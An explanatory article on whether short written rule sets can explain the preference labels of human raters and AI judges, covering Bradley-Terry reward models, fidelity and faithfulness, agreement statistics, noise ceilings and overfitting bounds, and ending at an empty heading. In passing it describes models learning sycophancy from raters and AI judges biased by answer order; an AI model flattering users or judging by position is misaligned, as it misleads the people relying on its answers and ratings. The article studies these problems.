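# Can short written rules explain the preference judgements of people and AI systems?

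## Raters, preference labels and written rules

A preference label records that a rater, who may be a person or an AI model, chose one of two options over the other. In work on language models, the systems behind chatbots, the options are usually two answers to the same request. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard record as a prompt, two responses and an annotation that selects the better response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) prints a pair of answers that could make up such a record, both to a question about how to sleep better. One answer is a single sentence about regular bedtimes, caffeine and a dark room. The other has headings, numbered steps and a closing rule of thumb. If a rater picks the fuller answer, the label records that choice but not the reason for it. The rater may have preferred the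 numbered steps, the extra advice or just the length.

According to Lambert, paid professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular language models, following detailed instructions that the buyer and the vendor have agreed on. A typical contract runs for six weeks with a batch each week, and buyers expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. Members of the public also supply labels on the website Chatbot Arena, where they compare the answers of different models and their votes determine a ranking. Developers can also use an AI judge, a language model prompted to rate or compare texts. Lambert dates this practice to models of the GPT-4 class, the first whose judgements were consistent enough. He reports that academic work finds AI labels perform about as well as human ones in training, but that the leading companies still guard their human preference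 data as a competitive asset.

Some preference labels come from choices people had already made for other purposes, without anyone asking them to compare texts. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, gathered 317 million of these judgements on 2.8 million texts: which patches a software project merged, which papers a conference accepted, and which jokes readers voted up.

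### Scores without reasons

The labels are used to rank models and also to train them, through a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The developer collects labels and uses them to train a reward model, a neural network that predicts which answer a rater will prefer. The language model then produces millions of answers, which the reward model scores in place of the rater. Further training makes the language model more likely to produce answers that score well.

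Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. Each option has a score s, and the probability that the rater chooses A over B is the logistic function of the difference between the scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Only the difference counts, so 7 points against 5 gives the same chance as 2 against 0. In training, the penalty for each labelled pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.13 if the model gave that choice 88%, and 2.13 if it gave it 12%. Training adjusts the model's scores to reduce this penalty. The logistic curve that turns score differences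 into probabilities is an assumption about raters. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives it as a special case of a more general model, which holds only under particular assumptions about how quality is distributed.

A reward model of this kind takes the question and the answer, and its last layer turns its internal state into one number, with no reasons attached. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that this number need only put the answers in the right order, so any transformation of the true reward that keeps the order would work. A score of 4.2 therefore has no natural unit, and no labelled part of it measures politeness or truth. If one rater rewards length and another rewards information, but both make the same choices on the same pairs, their labels will train identical reward models.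 Rankings don't show a rater's reasons either. As Findeis and colleagues note, neither a reward model nor a summary statistic can show why a rater preferred one text, and there are usually too many pairs, and they are too long, for anyone to work it out by reading.

The missing reasons matter to anyone auditing training data, because a model can learn a rater's bad habits along with the good judgement. Lambert lists several such habits: judging an answer by its opening, rewarding agreement with the user's beliefs (sycophancy), and favouring length or heavy formatting. Researchers already search published collections for these biases. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), for example, traces sycophancy through three collections, with 41,787 examples left after filtering. Reasons also matter to the people being judged. A job applicant whom a system ranks below a rival needs a reason,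 such as "prefer candidates without gaps in employment", rather than just a score, to contest the ranking.

### Four meanings of "explain"

A rule set is a short list of plain-language rules, such as "Select the more polite output", meant to explain a rater's labels. Findeis and colleagues use a language model to extract rules of this kind from preference data, and call the resulting list a constitution. It is an open question whether any such list can capture everything a rater responds to. Spangher and colleagues found that models with direct access to the texts and the choices predicted preferences better than written criteria did in every field they examined, from software to short stories.

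In *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026) asked 54 people to sort Italian recipes by preference, which gave 210 labelled pairs per person. They trained a separate neural network on each person's pairs, then used inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples, to find a short list of rules with the same verdicts as the network. A typical list rewards vegetables, meat and difficulty, and penalises stewing as well as dairy products in a first course. The rules are ranked, and a lower rule counts only when the higher ones leave a tie.

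Fossemò and colleagues define an explanation as a model that is simple enough to read and that approximates the network, over some stated range of cases, almost as closely as any model of its type could. The definition is precise and useful. It also leaves out how the network arrives at its verdicts and whether those verdicts are any good, and many people would expect an explanation to cover at least one of these. "The rules explain the rater" can in fact carry four meanings:

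- **Fidelity:** the verdicts derived from the rules match the rater's own verdicts on new cases.
- **Accuracy:** the verdicts derived from the rules match the correct answer.
- **Process faithfulness:** the rules describe what actually produced the rater's verdicts.
- **Plausibility:** the rules convince a reader, whether or not they are true.

In the recipe experiments, rules that closely matched a network's verdicts were much less accurate about the taste of the person it imitated. To explain the network's verdict on a pair of recipes, Fossemò and colleagues made 105 slightly altered copies of the pair, had the network label them, and searched for rules that fitted those labels. They measured fidelity by checking the rules against the network's verdict on the original pair. With the smallest alterations, the two agreed 98.06% of the time. To measure accuracy, they used the survey in which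 each person had rated ingredients and cooking methods from 1 to 10. They rebuilt each list of rules, replacing the weights and priorities found by the search with the person's own ratings, and compared the verdicts of the two versions. These agreed in only 58.09% of cases. With the largest alterations, fidelity was much lower, at 65.82%, and accuracy slightly higher, at 62.04%.

The 98% figure should be discounted somewhat. The network gives nearly all copies that barely differ from the original the same label, so one rule is enough to fit them. Fossemò and colleagues also left out the cases (5 to 10% on average) in which the search found no rule. The accuracy measure depends on how ratings are turned into verdicts, and they acknowledge that there are other ways to do this. Still, agreement with the network was 32 points higher with no gain in agreement with the person.

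An invented rater shows how far the meanings can come apart. This rater always picks the more flattering of two answers, in a collection where the flattering answer is always false. Suppose that only the flattering answers contain exclamation marks. Then "prefer the answer with more exclamation marks" has perfect fidelity, although it picks the false answer every time, misdescribes what moves the rater, and would strike most readers as silly. Suppose also that whoever compiled the collection gave the true answers odd file numbers. "Prefer the answer with the odd file number" is then perfectly accurate, and as an account of this rater it is worthless in every other respect. (For many preferences, such as which of two jokes is funnier, there may be no correct answer apart from what people prefer, and the question of accuracy lapses.)

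Plausibility is the easiest of the four to obtain. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast it with faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects a model's true reasoning process. They consider a system in which a separate component learns from justifications that people wrote, then writes one for each of the model's decisions. These will sound like human reasons, but they may have no connection to the computation behind the decisions. A rule for the invented rater could be plausible in the same way. "Prefers the more professional tone" sounds like a sensible habit, but if tone is unrelated to both flattery and truth in the collection, the rule matches the rater and the facts only by chance. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about cases such as a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation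 that is convincing but false. They suggest that this combination may be worse than any other.

Usefulness does not prove faithfulness either. In a thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg, a system highlights the words that supposedly mattered to its answer, but it actually picks random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlights than without them, because the plausible-looking ones accompany right answers. Every highlight is still a false claim about the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore reject human opinion as a test of faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

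Fidelity looks like a better test, and researchers often use it, but many false descriptions of how a rater decides will also have high fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the practice to an assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They state the assumption so that others can debate it, and leave its defence to later work. It is fairly safe to infer that different verdicts mean different reasoning. If a rater's choices involve no chance, a rule set that gives different verdicts from the rater cannot be a complete description of how the rater decides. The converse is much shakier, since one pupil may know the multiplication table by heart while another adds up on her fingers, and both hand in the same answers.

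When a rater's choices depend on chance, even a complete description of the process can have low fidelity. Suppose a rater tosses a coin for every pair, choosing the first answer on heads and the second on tails. That rule describes the whole process, but anyone who applies it with a fresh coin will match the rater only half the time and choose the correct answer only half the time. An employer who paid for expert judgement would also find it hard to believe that the rater used this rule. The rule therefore has process faithfulness but lacks the other three properties.

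Few real rule sets will be wholly faithful or wholly unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that an explanation simplifies, so some input will always show a difference between the explanation and the process it describes. They would ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and kinds of input, rather than reject it because of one counterexample.

### One hundred pairs

Suppose a rater compares 100 pairs of answers and picks the longer answer 80% of the time, regardless of how else the two differ. The longer answer states more facts in 90 of the pairs, and the shorter answer states more in the other 10. An analyst who has only the texts and the labels tests rule A, "prefer the longer answer", and rule B, "prefer the answer with more facts".

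Rule A, which favours the longer answer, matches the rater's choice in 80 of 100 pairs. Rule B, which favours the answer with more facts, matches in 74. Guessing would match about 50, so both rules look like good explanations. In 90 of the pairs the longer answer also has more facts, so the rules favour the same answer, and each matches the rater in 72. The difference between their totals comes from the other ten pairs, where Rule A matches in eight and Rule B in two. The analyst can't tell whether Rule A's 20 failures count against it without knowing how often the rater would repeat the same choice. A company would probably prefer Rule B as an explanation, because it would rather hear that its raters reward information than length.

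## How to measure fidelity when the rater is inconsistent

The rater in the hundred pairs picks the longer answer 80% of the time. If the same pair comes up twice, the rater picks the longer answer both times with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the shorter one both times with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Retest agreement is therefore 68%. No rule about the texts could be expected to match more than 80% of these choices, so Rule A did as well as any rule can, despite its 20 failures. In practice an analyst has to estimate the 80% from the labels.

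### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of held-out pairs on which the rule set and the rater give the same verdict. It is easy to understand but misleading when one verdict dominates. For example, a rater might choose the first answer in 90 of 100 pairs because the stronger model's answer usually came first. A rule set that always picks the first answer would then have 90% raw agreement without explaining why the rater preferred those answers.

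Real datasets can be just as lopsided. In SummEval, a set of rated summaries, 89% of the human consistency ratings were the top mark, according to figures in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). An AI judge that gave every summary the top mark would match 89% of those ratings. RewardBench, a test set for reward models, originally listed every correct answer first, so a judge that always picked the first answer would have scored 100%. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, shuffled the answer order before using RewardBench to test AI judges.

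Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the two parties chose independently, each picking the first answer at its usual rate. For the rule set that always picks the first answer, p_o and p_e are both 90%, so kappa is 0. Suppose a second rule set picks the second answer in all ten pairs where the rater did, but also in 15 pairs where the rater chose the first. Its observed agreement is only 85%. Since it picks the first answer 75% of the time, p_e is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70%, and kappa is 0.5.

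If both parties choose each position half the time, p_e is 50% and kappa is 2p_o − 1. On JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers, Norman and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B matched 66.4% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.283, and Claude Opus 4.6 matched 95.6%, with a kappa of 0.875. On MT-Bench, a set of expert preferences between chatbot answers, they report that kappa was on average 38.6 points lower than raw agreement. They attribute this gap to chance agreement, which can explain only part of it. With the chance level of one third that they assume, 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, but they report about 0.48. Their raw figure excludes the pairs that people called ties, while their kappa seems to include them, which probably explains much of the gap.

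The way ties are scored can greatly change the measured agreement between raters. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people and AI judges compared research ideas and could call a pair equal. Two human annotators gave the same verdict in 44% of cases and opposite verdicts in 10%. In the other 46%, one called a tie and the other didn't. Their agreement is 44% if those cases count as disagreement, 67% if they get half credit, and 90% if they count as agreement.

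Kappa can also be too severe. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on the use of remembered preferences, two annotators checked whether 200 test pairs were properly controlled. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time, but kappa was 0. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reported the same paradox among scientists who checked 908 review comments, and favoured Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that estimates chance agreement differently. AC1 would be above 0.99 for the *PairPref* check, but it would also be 0.89 for the rule set that always picks the first answer. AC1 suits a check on whether two careful annotators agree. Kappa is safer for testing a rule set, because a constant answer could otherwise pass for an explanation.

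Neither coefficient accounts for an inconsistent rater. If the longer answer comes first in half of the hundred pairs, Rule A has a kappa of 0.6, even though no rule could do better.

### Degrees of confidence and single rules

Many rule sets can give a score as well as a verdict. If seven of ten rules favour the first answer, the analyst can record 0.7 rather than just "first". AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well these scores separate pairs in which the rater chose the first answer from pairs in which the rater chose the second. It is the probability that a randomly chosen pair from the first group has a higher score than one from the second, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

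AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be perfect even when the verdicts are poor. For example, a rule set that gives 0.9 to every pair in which the rater chose the first answer and 0.8 to every other pair has an AUC of 1. But if scores above 0.5 are read as "first", the verdict is "first" for every pair.

Log loss depends on the size of the scores. It averages the penalty used to train reward models, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the rater's actual choice. Suppose three analysts all accept Rule A but differ in how sure they are of it. For the rater in the hundred pairs, an analyst who gives the longer answer an 80% chance has an expected log loss of 0.50. An analyst who gives it 99% has an expected log loss of 0.93, which is worse than the 0.69 for calling every pair 50–50. An analyst who gives it 100% has an infinite log loss after one miss.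 All three have the same raw agreement. A rule set that yields only verdicts has no log loss until someone attaches probabilities to them.

A single rule often applies to only some of the pairs, so it needs two figures, coverage and rule accuracy. Suppose "avoid insulting the user" applies to two pairs in a hundred and favours the rater's choice in both. Its accuracy is 100%, but adding it to guesswork raises expected agreement only from 50% to 51%. A rule that covers 90 pairs with 65% accuracy would raise it to 63.5%. These gains don't add up across rules, because the rules overlap. Rules A and B favour the same answer in 90 of the hundred pairs, and adding Rule B to Rule A gains nothing. Inconsistency also limits rule accuracy. For this rater, 75% accuracy is close to the best possible, but if the rater were perfectly consistent, all the errors would be due to the rule.

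### Deriving the noise ceiling

Suppose a rater chooses option A in pair i with probability p_i, and each showing of the pair is a fresh draw. A predictor that names A will be right with probability p_i, and one that names B with probability 1 − p_i. The best possible predictor always names the likelier choice. Its average accuracy over all pairs is the noise ceiling:

c = E[max(p_i, 1 − p_i)]

Two showings give the same verdict if both produce A or both produce B. Retest agreement is therefore:

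a = E[p_i² + (1 − p_i)²]

An analyst can measure a by showing pairs twice. The separate probabilities p_i stay hidden, so c has to be inferred, and a confines it to a range:

a ≤ c ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

The lower limit holds because the rater's first verdict can be used to predict the second. This prediction is right with frequency a, and no predictor can be right more often than c.

To derive the upper limit, let d_i = |2p_i − 1| measure how lopsided a pair is, from 0 for a coin toss to 1 when the choice is certain. Then max(p_i, 1 − p_i) = (1 + d_i)/2 and p_i² + (1 − p_i)² = (1 + d_i²)/2. Averaging over pairs gives 2c − 1 = E[d_i] and 2a − 1 = E[d_i²]. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so 2a − 1 ≥ (2c − 1)². Taking the square root and rearranging gives c ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1))/2.

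For the rater in the hundred pairs, p is always 0.8 or 0.2 and d is always 0.6. Retest agreement is 68%, and the upper limit is (1 + √0.36)/2 = 80%. The true ceiling is also 80%, because d is the same for every pair. A rule set that scores 68% gains 18 of the 30 possible points over guessing, or 60%. Rule B, which scores 74%, gains 80% of those points, and Rule A gains all of them.

A different rater could have the same retest agreement but a much lower ceiling. Suppose this rater is certain about 36 pairs in a hundred and tosses a coin for the other 64. Repeat judgements will agree on all of the 36 and, on average, half of the 64, which again makes 68%. The best predictor also gets the 36 and half of the 64 right, so the ceiling is 68%, and a rule set that scores 68% predicts this rater as well as possible. An analyst who has only the retest figure of 68% can therefore tell only that this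 rule set has achieved between 60% and 100% of the possible gain over chance.

Showing each pair a third time doesn't distinguish the two raters. The chance of three identical verdicts is (1 + 3E[d_i²])/4, which depends on the same average as before, so it is 52% for both. A fourth showing does distinguish them, because the four verdicts split two against two in 15% of pairs for the first rater and 24% for the second. One or two hundred pairs should be enough to detect this difference.

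All of this assumes that the showings are independent. A person who remembers the earlier verdict and repeats it to stay consistent raises both retest agreement and the estimated ceiling, which makes the rules look worse than they are. A real change of taste between the two sessions has the opposite effect.

### Labels from several raters

Most preference datasets pool labels from many people. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes the standard model, in which each annotator has a personal utility for each answer, random noise affects each choice, and training fits one scoring function to everyone's labels. Like that scoring function, a rule set that gives one verdict per pair has to fit all the annotators' labels at once.

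If 80% of a large pool of people always pick the longer answer and 20% always pick the shorter, each person's retest agreement is 100%. Yet two labels for the same pair, from two people drawn at random, agree only 68% of the time, and no single rule set can match more than 80% of the labels. Someone who sees only the pooled labels can't distinguish this pool from a single inconsistent rater. If the labels included the raters' names and some pairs were repeated, an analyst could see that two short rules, one for each group, would match every label.

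Researchers commonly treat such disagreement as noise anyway. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) traces this practice to the training procedure's assumption that aggregating labels recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. It argues that labels range from stable preferences, through weak ones that depend on context, to responses with no preference behind them, and that the field lacks tools to tell them apart. Retests are a partial remedy because they can expose arbitrary responses, but not a fixed habit such as always choosing the first answer, which will repeat perfectly.

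Several labels per pair make a better target than one. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe streets looked in photographs, and the reliability of a single rating was only 0.138. That would limit a model's correlation with single ratings to about 0.37. Each image had 7.4 ratings on average, and averaging them raised the limit to 0.737. The paper's model reached a correlation of 0.262 with the averaged ratings, roughly 35% of that limit.

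Putting the observed vote shares straight into the formula for c overstates the ceiling, because whichever side happens to be ahead counts as the winner. *TASTE* (2026), in which panels of five compared AI-made graphic designs, reports 74.1% as the accuracy of one rater against the majority of the other four. That figure is actually the average share of the panel on the winning side, so each rater's own vote helps decide the majority they are compared with. A 3–2 split counts as 60%, although each of the three faces a tie among the other four and each of the two faces a majority against them. Five people tossing coins would score 69% on the same formula. Agreement between pairs of raters doesn't have this flaw, and the limits above then apply to the pool.

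### Completeness

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, turned the share of the achievable gain into a general measure of how much a theory explains:

completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

The working-paper version, *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), applies this measure to the way people play an unfamiliar game. The data were 16,660 choices in 359 games, each with three possible actions. Guessing was wrong 66% of the time. A theory in which players differ in how many steps they reason ahead about their opponents was wrong 49% of the time. The lowest achievable error was 41%, found using a lookup table that predicts the most common action for each game in the training data. The theory therefore removed 17 of a possible 25 points of error, making it 68% complete. On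 another selection of games, the theory's error was lower, at 44%, but the table's error also fell, to 34%, and completeness was 67%.

A lookup table works here because there were about 46 choices per game. Most preference collections have only one label per pair, so a table won't work for them. The obvious substitute is a trained reward model, whose accuracy on held-out pairs stands in for the ceiling. But the reward model may fall short of that ceiling. As Fudenberg and colleagues point out, a trained algorithm gives only a lower bound on the best achievable performance. A benchmark that is too low can make a theory look much more complete than it is. In their data, decision trees, a standard machine-learning method, were wrong 45% of the time on the first selection of games. If the trees replaced the table as the benchmark, the same theory would seem 81% complete.

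If a reward model's accuracy is used as the ceiling, a worse reward model makes the rules look better. Suppose p = 0.8 and the reward model reaches 74%. A rule set that scores 68% then appears to capture 18 out of 24 points of the achievable gain over chance, or 75%, when the true figure is 18 out of 30, or 60%. If the reward model reached only 68%, the same rules would appear to capture all of it.

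Retest agreement limits this error because it puts an upper limit on the ceiling without relying on any model. In this example, the ceiling is between the reward model's 74% and the retest limit of 80%, so the rule set's completeness is between 60% and 75%. Reporting that range would be more honest than reporting either end.

The result also depends on the error measure and the baseline. Suppose the rule set that scores 68% assigns a 68% probability to each of its verdicts. Its log loss is 0.63, against 0.69 for guessing and 0.50 for the best possible predictor, which makes it 34% complete rather than 60%. If the rater picks the first answer 90% of the time, the fair baseline is always picking the first answer, and a rule set that only matches that baseline has a completeness of zero.

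The best achievable accuracy also depends on what information the predictor has. Fudenberg and colleagues observe that 55% accuracy would be excellent for forecasting share prices from past prices but terrible for forecasting the movement of planets. In their data on how people value lotteries, the lowest achievable error was 65.58 when the predictor had to make the same prediction for everyone. It was 55.45 when the predictor knew which of three types each person belonged to, because some of the apparent noise was stable disagreement between people. The two figures come from different test samples, so the comparison is rough.

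A theory can score high on completeness just by being flexible enough to fit almost anything. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang therefore add a second measure, restrictiveness, which is a model's average error on artificial data sets. A good model fits real data well and most artificial data badly. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) raises a related objection, that the original measure scores only the best-fitting version of a theory, without accounting for how likely that version was in advance. Both objections apply to rule sets. "Prefer detailed answers, unless the detail is excessive" can fit a rater who likes long answers and one who likes short answers, depending on what the reader counts as excessive.

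### How consistent people and AI judges are

Few studies so far have had people judge the same AI answers twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to one of their own past questions, one written with access to personal memories and the other without. Ten returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again. In *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), researchers compared long answers to questions about the scientific literature. They judged some of these again after at least two weeks, and a second expert in a similar field also judged 400 examples. In *TaP* (2025), people and AI models labelled answers to 300 prompts.

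Tests of AI judges are cheaper and more common than tests of human raters. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeatedly gave two judges 29 tasks at temperature 1.0, which leaves considerable randomness in a model's output. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran several judges three times on MT-Bench. The most reliable, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict on all three runs in 61.3% of cases, so pairs of runs agreed at most 74% of the time on average.

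The last column of the table applies the limits derived above.

| Source | Who gave the two verdicts | Agreement | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Same person, all pairs | 68% | 68–80% |
| | Same person, first verdict "much better" | 74% | 74–85% |
| | Same person, first verdict "slightly better" | 59% | 59–71% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Same expert | 94% | 94–97% |
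| | Two experts | 82% | 82–90% |
| *TaP* | Two people | about 80% | 80–89% |
| | Two AI models | over 90% | at least 90% |
| *The Coin Flip Judge?* | Same AI judge | about 86% | 86–92% |
| *Rating Roulette* | Same AI judge (Qwen 3) | at most 74% | at most 85% |

These ceilings are approximate because the limits assume two options, and some of the raters could also declare a tie. A third option raises the upper limit slightly. *TripScore* (2025), a paper on AI travel planning, calculates a ceiling of 83.9% from 71.7% agreement between people choosing among three verdicts. The two-option formula would give 82.9%. The paper then reports that a model that agreed with people 60.3% of the time reached 82% of the human ceiling. That share is measured from zero, and the model made only 53% of the possible gain over the one-third agreement that guessing would achieve.

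The retest figure in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is 68%, the same as in the example above, but with 75 pairs the margin of error is about 11 points either way. The paper also describes something close to a rule set. A language model proposed criteria from labelled examples, about a dozen remained after merging, and a regression gave each a weight. The weighted criteria predicted 72.8% of the choices that people had marked "much better". That is between 66% and 95% of the achievable gain over guessing, given a ceiling of 74 to 85%. The fair ceiling is probably lower still, because the test participants had no part in the training and even self-consistent people may disagree with one another.

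The experts in Zhao and colleagues' study repeated their own verdicts 94% of the time and agreed with a colleague 82% of the time. Most of their disagreement must therefore come from stable differences between them, so rules fitted to one expert could in principle do better than rules fitted to all of them. The best AI judge in the study, OpenAI's o3, matched 65.1% of the votes. Even if agreement between two experts is the ceiling, that is less than half of the achievable gain over chance, so the raters' inconsistency doesn't explain the shortfall well. It isn't clear why these experts were so much more consistent than the ten people in the memory experiment. They were trained specialists comparing the work of different models, whereas in the memory experiment one model had written both answers. Remembering their earlier votes may also have helped the experts.

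An AI judge's noise ceiling depends partly on its temperature setting. Norman and colleagues cite earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdicts over 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% at temperature 1. In their own runs at temperature 0, the average retest reliability of 16 judges was 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench. Noise can explain almost none of the failures of rules fitted to such consistent judges, much as with the rules that Fossemò and colleagues fitted to neural networks. At higher temperatures, consistency varies widely between questions. The two judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* changed their verdicts about 14% of the time overall, but one of them did so 56% of the time on a single question, and each exceeded 20% on eight questions. With the inconsistency concentrated in a few pairs, the ceiling will be nearer to 86% than to 92%.

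A judge can give consistent verdicts on repeats and still be biased by the order of the answers. In tests by Norman and colleagues, the small model Qwen 3 8B had a retest reliability of 0.992, but it favoured one of the two positions in 69% of its verdicts, whichever answer was there. Rules that mention only the answers' content can't capture this bias. If a judge never varies on repeats but reverses its verdict in a share f of pairs when the answers swap places, such rules can match at most 1 − f/2 of its verdicts when the order is randomised. GPT-4o-mini reversed 38% of its verdicts on JudgeBench, so content rules would have a ceiling of about 81%. Newer models are less affected by order. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, swapping the answers left at least 89.0% of GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts unchanged on novelty, feasibility and expected effectiveness, and at least 80.3% of Claude Opus 4.8's.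 These lowest figures give ceilings of about 94% and 90%, which a rule set could exceed only by including a rule about position.

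## How explanations overfit noisy labels

The noise ceiling limits how well a rule set can predict a rater's new verdicts, but it can score above that ceiling on the labels the analyst used to find the rules. Some of those labels result from the rater's inconsistency, and an analyst who tries enough candidate rules will find some that happen to match those labels too. This is overfitting, and it shows up as a lower score on held-out pairs.

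### The best of 400 worthless rules

Searches for rules often start with hundreds of candidates. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) had language models propose 400 rules for each dataset. Findeis and colleagues tested 400 rules on 1,000 labelled pairs when they looked for biases, though their main experiments drew rules from only 65 pairs.

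A worthless rule that applies to every pair favours the rater's choice half the time. On 65 labels, it matches 32.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 4.0. If all 400 candidate rules are worthless and independent of each other, the best should match 44 or 45 labels, or 68%, which is about three standard deviations above the average. On 1,000 labels, the standard deviation is 15.8 matches, and the best rule should reach only 55%. An analyst whose best rule has 68% accuracy has therefore learned almost nothing if there were 65 labels, but a good deal if there were 1,000.

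With nine labels, a worthless rule matches all of them with probability 1/512. The chance that at least one of the 400 rules does so is 1 − (511/512)^400, or 54%. In practice the chance may be higher. In the method of Findeis and colleagues, a language model reads a labelled pair and proposes rules that would explain the choice, so each rule should match at least the pair it came from. That leaves eight labels to match by luck, and the chance that at least one rule matches all nine rises to 79%.

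Unlike these imaginary candidates, real ones overlap. For example, "prefer the longer answer" and "prefer the more detailed answer" will mostly favour the same answers, so 400 candidates offer fewer than 400 independent chances to fit the labels by luck. Real candidates also tend to be narrow, which makes a lucky fit more likely. A worthless rule that applies to only four pairs has a one in 16 chance of being right on all four, so about 25 of 400 such rules would have a perfect record.

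### How many labels rule out luck

An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits the luck of a single rule set. If someone fixes the rule set before looking at the labels, the probability that its accuracy on n independent labels exceeds its true accuracy by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). With K possible rule sets, the probability that at least one of them is this lucky is at most K times as large, because the chance that any of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate chances (the union bound). Setting K·exp(−2nt²) equal to a tolerated risk δ and solving for t gives:

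true accuracy ≥ training accuracy − √((ln K + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for all K rule sets at once, including the one the search selects.

For a guarantee of 5 points at 95% confidence, a single rule fixed in advance needs about 600 labels, and the best of 400 candidate rules needs about 1,800. The requirement rises slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates, but the number of possible rule sets grows very fast. There are about 2.9 × 10^25 ways to choose 30 rules from 100 fixed candidates. The natural logarithm of that number is 58.6, so the best of these sets needs about 12,300 labels for the same guarantee.

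A step-by-step search that adds the best remaining rule each time would examine only 2,565 of these sets, but K must still include every set the search could have reached with different labels. The figure of 12,300 also assumes that the 100 candidates existed before anyone saw the labels. If a language model writes them after reading the labels, K should include every list it might have written, which makes the requirement larger.

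### Description length

The union bound treats all K rule sets alike, although some are implausible. An analyst can instead assign each rule set h a prior probability P(h) before seeing the labels, with the probabilities summing to at most one. The term ln K then becomes ln(1/P(h)), so the guarantee is tighter for rule sets that seemed more likely in advance.

Language models can supply these priors because they assign a probability to any text. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, tested this with CLIP, a model that sorts images by matching them to a short text for each class. They built each text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, trying all 49,408 tokens in CLIP's vocabulary and keeping the one that most improved accuracy on the training images. On a standard collection of photographs in ten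 classes, the larger of two CLIP models, using the texts found this way, misclassified 2.3% of the training images and 2.8% of new ones. A bound that treats all texts as equally likely guaranteed an error below 12.8% on new images. Using a language model's probabilities instead lowered that limit to 6.3%.

A short rule needs fewer labels if a language model assigns it a high probability. If every token is equally likely, each one adds ln 49,408, or 10.8, to the rule's complexity (the negative log of its probability), so a five-token rule has a complexity of 54 and needs about 11,400 labels for the 5-point guarantee. A language model may assign the same rule a much higher probability. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, report a complexity of 17.4 for the prompt "Is this hate speech?", after giving the model a sentence about the task. About 4,100 labels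 would then be enough. Thirty rules of that complexity would total 522 and need about 105,000 labels, far more than the choice from 100 fixed candidates, because this calculation also accounts for writing the rules.

Small samples remain a problem even with a good prior. When Akinwande and colleagues used just 20 images per class, the error was 2.0% in training and 13.8% on new images. The guaranteed upper limit on the error was 63.4% using the language model's probabilities. Treating all texts as equally likely gave a limit of 167.5%, which is uninformative because error cannot exceed 100%. Madras and colleagues worked with 150 to 300 online comments that people had labelled as hate speech or not. A search for accuracy alone found a long prompt that lists race, religion and other characteristics. It was wrong on 8.7% of the training comments and 14.1% of new ones, hardly better than the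 14.5% for a plain question the researchers wrote by hand. A search that also penalised unlikely wording found "Is this hate speech?", which made more errors in training (13.1%) but fewer on new comments (11.2%). The confidence intervals for new comments overlap, so the improvement is only suggestive, and the guaranteed limit of 46.8% was far above the actual error.

The principle of minimum description length applies the same idea to the labels themselves. It measures an explanation by the number of bits needed to state the rules, plus the bits needed to list the labels once the rules are known. Stating 65 unpredictable labels takes 65 bits. The luckiest of the 400 worthless rules matches 44 of them, and with its help the labels take about 59 bits, a saving of six. But saying which of the 400 rules to use takes 8.6 bits, so the total is longer than the plain list and the principle rejects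 the rule. A genuine rule that matched 68% of 1,000 labels would save about 96 bits and easily repay its 8.6. (Both sums leave out the few bits needed to state the rule's error rate.)

### Short rules that leave the reader free

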